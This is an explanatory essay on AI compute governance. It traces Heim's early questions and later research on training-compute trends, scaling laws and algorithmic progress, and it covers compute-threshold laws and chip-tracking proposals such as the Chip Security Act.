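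In 2024, Sastry, Heim and their co-authors sorted the uses of compute policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarizes the scheme. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses large AI systems, and customer checks fall under it. Allocation means shifting compute between people and projects. It includes Heim's idea of public research funding and a more radical one, a government reserve large enough to speed up or slow down AI progress by releasing or withholding compute.

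Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. A government could limit exports to chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others, which would allow many ordinary uses but make a large training run difficult. Such chips did not exist when the authors wrote. They also discuss a cryptographic "start switch", similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, that would require several parties to approve a risky training run before it could begin. Later enforcement proposals include chips that report their location or can be switched off remotely.

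Heim and colleagues do not endorse every mechanism they describe. They warn that governments could use control over compute to invade privacy or entrench authoritarian rule, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They also tell readers to be suspicious of the full paper, because several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which rules on compute would affect.

Heim developed the part about cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper with seven co-authors. It would have compute providers secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against those who break them. Providers can do some of this without reading customers' data. They can use billing records to estimate the most compute a training run could have used. Internet traffic is a further clue, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with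 them, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Neither billing records nor traffic can show whether a model is dangerous. Where the same company owns the data centre and develops the model, as Google does, the provider is not an independent check on the developer.

Customer checks have since entered American law through export controls, the route that Anderljung thought could do harm. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to describe how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers, and to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. That rule is meant to keep foreign companies from getting around restrictions, so it gives the government little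 new information about what American developers are training.

Laws on AI safety instead use compute thresholds, a simple form of Avin's sliding scale. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Applies from | Main duties |
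|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | January 2026 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents |

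The two state laws set thresholds for both compute and revenue. California requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same revenue figure. This spares a university or small company that trains a large model, but it also exempts a small company whose model is as capable as a large company's. The EU has no revenue test, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities warrant it.

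Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with capability, a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and outsiders can check it. But they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to decide which precautions a model needs. This seems the right use for such a rough measure. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and American thresholds, in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year unless lawmakers raise it.

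A threshold also misses small specialised systems, even powerful ones. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, yet predicted protein structures better than any human could. If a system of that size could help someone design a pathogen, a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models.

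## The open questions and how far they have been answered

Heim's post ends with advice for researchers and few ideas for governments. In the conclusions to part 3 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, he writes that he had to rely on a small set of papers because few people studied trends in compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency. He suspected that a lack of data was the reason. Developers rarely published how much compute they used to train a model or what it cost, so anyone studying the trends had to build a dataset first.

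Heim asked for larger datasets, for experiments that measure algorithmic efficiency, and for economists who could explain chip prices and budgets. He also advised more people to become experts in AI hardware, or to work as machine-learning engineers at "safety-aligned organizations" and help them deploy gigantic models. The advice to engineers fits poorly with part 1, where Heim argued that more compute tends to produce more capable and possibly more dangerous systems. An engineer who gets a larger model to run contributes to this at any company. Heim hoped the models would be reliable, interpretable and steerable, but did not say how to recognise a safety-aligned organisation.

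Part 4, the appendix from November 2021, lists the questions Heim wrote down while he worked. He calls it "not a research agenda or anything close to it". The questions fall into eight groups: compute governance, the scaling hypothesis, compute prices, hardware, forecasts, the semiconductor industry, algorithmic efficiency and AI safety. Heim starred the ones he thought more important. These include how much of the growth in compute came from spending and how much from better hardware, which measures of hardware performance are most informative, which new kinds of computing to watch, and whether AI could speed up the design of AI chips.

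Under compute governance, Heim asks how much public research organisations spend on compute, how this compares with corporate laboratories, and whether to lobby for more. Lawfare puts the capacity of the National AI Research Resource at about 3.77 exaFLOP/s, or roughly 5,000 H100 chips. At one-third utilisation, the whole resource would need about three months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. But most academics may not be held back by a shortage of chips. In a CSET survey, they reported spending less on compute than industry researchers but using similar amounts of hardware, and most did not cite compute as a major reason to leave for a company. Researchers had also told Heim that knowing how to run a large training job was a more immediate problem than paying for it. The heaviest users in CSET's survey were more worried about access, so the average is a poor guide to the few groups that want to train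 large models.

### Better datasets and more secretive developers

Heim helped to fill the gap in the data. In February 2022 he, Jaime Sevilla and four colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 systems, up from 57 in the 2021 dataset. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of large-scale models that emerged in late 2015 and needed 10 to 100 times as much training compute as the others.

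One question in part 4 was which models a trend should include, and treating the largest models separately was one answer. Heim, posting as lennart, explained in a comment that his doubling time of 6.2 months left out the outliers and that including every model gave about seven months. At the slower rate, compute grows less than half as much over five years.

The group behind the paper founded Epoch in 2022 and introduced it on LessWrong as an organisation "investigating the road to Transformative AI". Epoch's public database is the kind of resource Heim had asked for.

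Leading developers have meanwhile become more secretive. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and that companies were especially opaque about training data and compute. The index added companies and harder criteria between those years, which partly explains the fall.

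Some developers of open-weight models still publish figures for training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model. Epoch has to estimate the figures for most of the leading closed models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute in documentation that regulators can request, so regulators may now be able to get figures that developers don't publish.

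### Spending or hardware

The starred question about the growth in compute has a fairly clear answer. Epoch AI estimates that higher spending accounts for about 76% of the yearly growth and better hardware for 24%, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply.

Heim initially guessed that hardware performance was improving faster than Moore's Law. In a 2022 Epoch study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that performance per dollar improved more slowly than Moore's Law, doubling every 2.5 years rather than every two. Epoch's newer estimate is a doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's Law, but it covers only the period since 2023.

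Heim cared about how much of the growth in compute came from spending and how much from better hardware, because budgets are limited. Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP is about $300 billion for the United States. If costs rise at Epoch's rate of 3.5-fold a year from the $100 million that GPT-4 cost, they will reach this limit in about six and a half years. If better hardware had supplied half of the fivefold yearly growth in compute, they would take about ten years. Because spending supplies a large share of the growth, the trend has less time left than Heim hoped.

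The date depends on the cost estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the same increase takes about nine years. The paper also answered another of Heim's questions, how the price of compute breaks down. For several leading models, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost and energy for 2 to 6%.

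Heim had expected both results. In a footnote to *Transformative AI and Compute*, he calculated that an Nvidia A100 uses $6,800 of electricity a year and costs $200,000 to $300,000 to buy. Those figures match a server with eight A100 chips, but the ratio of electricity to purchase price still holds. He also suspected that engineering costs were too large to ignore.

### What a chip's advertised speed leaves out

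The second half of part 4 deals with the starred question about metrics. Utilisation falls short of a chip's peak FLOP/s partly because data arrives slowly. The work may also not divide evenly among thousands of processing units, and the software may translate a program poorly for the chip. Ten chips with a peak of 10 teraFLOP/s each therefore deliver less than 100 teraFLOP/s together.

Heim emphasised the problem of memory most. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read about 2 terabytes a second from its own memory, so a workload that needs fewer than about 156 operations for every byte read leaves some of the chip's speed unused. Heim called this unused speed a "processing overhang" and thought a better interconnect could make it usable.

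Heim's appendix wrongly listed the A100's memory bandwidth as 2 gigabytes a second, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested correcting it to 2 terabytes. The error reversed Heim's comparison by making a chip's own memory look much slower than the links between chips, which he listed at 600 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's NVLink and 64 for a standard connection. With the correction, the memory is about 3 times as fast as NVLink and about 31 times as fast as the standard connection. Heim had described the difference as "orders of magnitude", which is too strong for NVLink.

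Peak speed also depends on the format of the numbers. The same A100 reaches 19.5 teraFLOP/s on ordinary 32-bit numbers, a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak. When Nvidia replaced the V100 with the A100, it roughly doubled the memory bandwidth and the speed of the units built for neural networks, but barely raised 32-bit performance. Anyone who tracked only the 32-bit figure would have missed most of the improvement. The American export rules partly correct for this by using total processing performance, which accounts for the length of the numbers.

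Even the word "operation" is ambiguous. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which some people count as one operation and others as two. Heim did not think the difference mattered for long-term trends, and he was right, since a factor of two equals about six months of growth. It matters more for laws with fixed thresholds. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations by one method is 7.5 × 10²⁵ by the other, which is below the threshold in California and New York, so regulators need to specify how developers should count.

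Heim recommended measuring how long hardware takes to train a real model, using results that manufacturers submit to the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Training time already reflects memory, software and utilisation. But a benchmark covers only certain workloads, and a regulator cannot use it to predict how well a cluster could train a different model.

### Why PanGu-α used less compute than GPT-3

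Heim was puzzled by PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that Huawei helped to develop. It had more parameters than GPT-3 (207 billion compared with 175 billion), but by his figures it was trained with far less compute (5.83 × 10²² FLOP compared with 3.64 × 10²³). He asked why its developers had stopped there and whether more training would have improved it.

A common approximation explains the difference:

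**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Dividing Heim's compute figures by six times the number of parameters therefore gives the number of training tokens, about 47 billion for PanGu-α and 347 billion for GPT-3. PanGu-α is the larger model but used less compute because it was trained on far less text, about 0.2 tokens per parameter compared with about 2 for GPT-3.

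Heim's figure for GPT-3 is probably somewhat too high. OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Rounding a petaflop/s-day up to 10²⁰ FLOP, as Heim does in the appendix, gives exactly his figure of 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected figure gives about 1.7 tokens per parameter, so the explanation still holds.

Four months after the appendix, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that both models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should use about 20 training tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and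 used about the same compute.

By this rule, compute is about 120 times the square of the number of parameters, which answers Heim's question about the ratio between them. PanGu-α's compute would have suited a model with about 22 billion parameters, trained on about 440 billion tokens. More training would very likely have helped PanGu-α. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, its error from too little text is about seven times its error from limited size. They fitted the formula to mostly English text, so this is only a rough guide for a Chinese model. These results don't explain why the developers stopped training. They may have lacked time, chips or suitable text.

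Training a model to a given quality takes the least compute at 20 tokens per parameter, but training a smaller model on more tokens saves compute every time someone uses it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A model's size alone is therefore an even worse guide to its training compute than it was in 2021.

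### How fast algorithms improve

Heim wanted someone to update the ImageNet estimate of algorithmic progress and to build a similar dataset for another task. Researchers at Epoch did both. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu re-examined ImageNet in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Both papers found faster progress than OpenAI's original estimate, though Ho and colleagues give a wide range for the halving time, from 5 to 14 months.

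In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from. They note that the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so it hardly appears in small experiments. Taking this into account, the team estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold for the largest models.

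Aaron Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, listed on LessWrong's *Compute Governance* topic page, gives by far the highest figure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7× |
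| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition on ImageNet | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest language models, 2012 to 2023 | 10 months | 2.2× |
| Scher | Catching up with existing capabilities | 2 months | 60× |

The first four estimates are closer than they look, given their uncertainty. Scher's is different because it measures the progress of developers who are catching up. They can copy methods that others have tested and train on the outputs of better models, while the leaders have to find out what works. A rate of 60-fold a year also could not last long. After five years, a capability that had needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁶, less than AlexNet used in 2012.

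The difference is large for a government that relies on compute thresholds, even over a short period. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The compute it needs falls to 10²⁴ in about four and a half years at the original ImageNet rate, in a little over two years at the rate Ho and colleagues found, and in about seven months at Scher's rate. Work by Gundlach and colleagues also casts doubt on the single multiplier in the effective-compute formula. If some algorithms help most at large scale, a leading company gains more from them than a small developer does, and its lead can grow.

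Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as a reason to stop seeing chips as a permanent chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite American controls. The example shows that better methods can make up for some missing hardware. It doesn't show that hardware has stopped mattering, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips and the article itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

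### Switching chips off remotely

Under AI safety, Heim asked whether someone could turn hardware off remotely or build in a self-destruct mechanism. He later worked on a version of the first question at RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), which he wrote with Gabriel Kulp and other colleagues, describes a design called offline licensing. The chip counts the work it has done and stops at a limit until the owner installs a new licence with a valid cryptographic signature. A government could then disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence, without finding the chip or sending it a signal.

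Heim has been cautious about such mechanisms. In his 2024 blog post *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, he pointed out that they don't affect chips already in use and that an owner with physical access to a chip can try to break its protections. His questions in part 4 also suggest that a flaw in an off switch could let attackers disable a whole fleet of chips. He asked there whether attackers could use flaws in common processors, such as Spectre and Meltdown, to take over other people's compute or make it unusable.

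Congress has concentrated on the easier task of locating chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help detect such smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*.

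The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies or location signals. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the chip's secret key or otherwise faking its answer.

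CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city. Inspections could distinguish the data centres, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical, and the department could meet it by requiring surprise visits.

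The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recounts in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tracking software. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though tracking chips through software that cooperative customers install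 is a weaker test than tracking chips held by smugglers.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. The final text could still differ from the committee's version, which calls for ways to verify a chip's location but does not require a way to turn it off.
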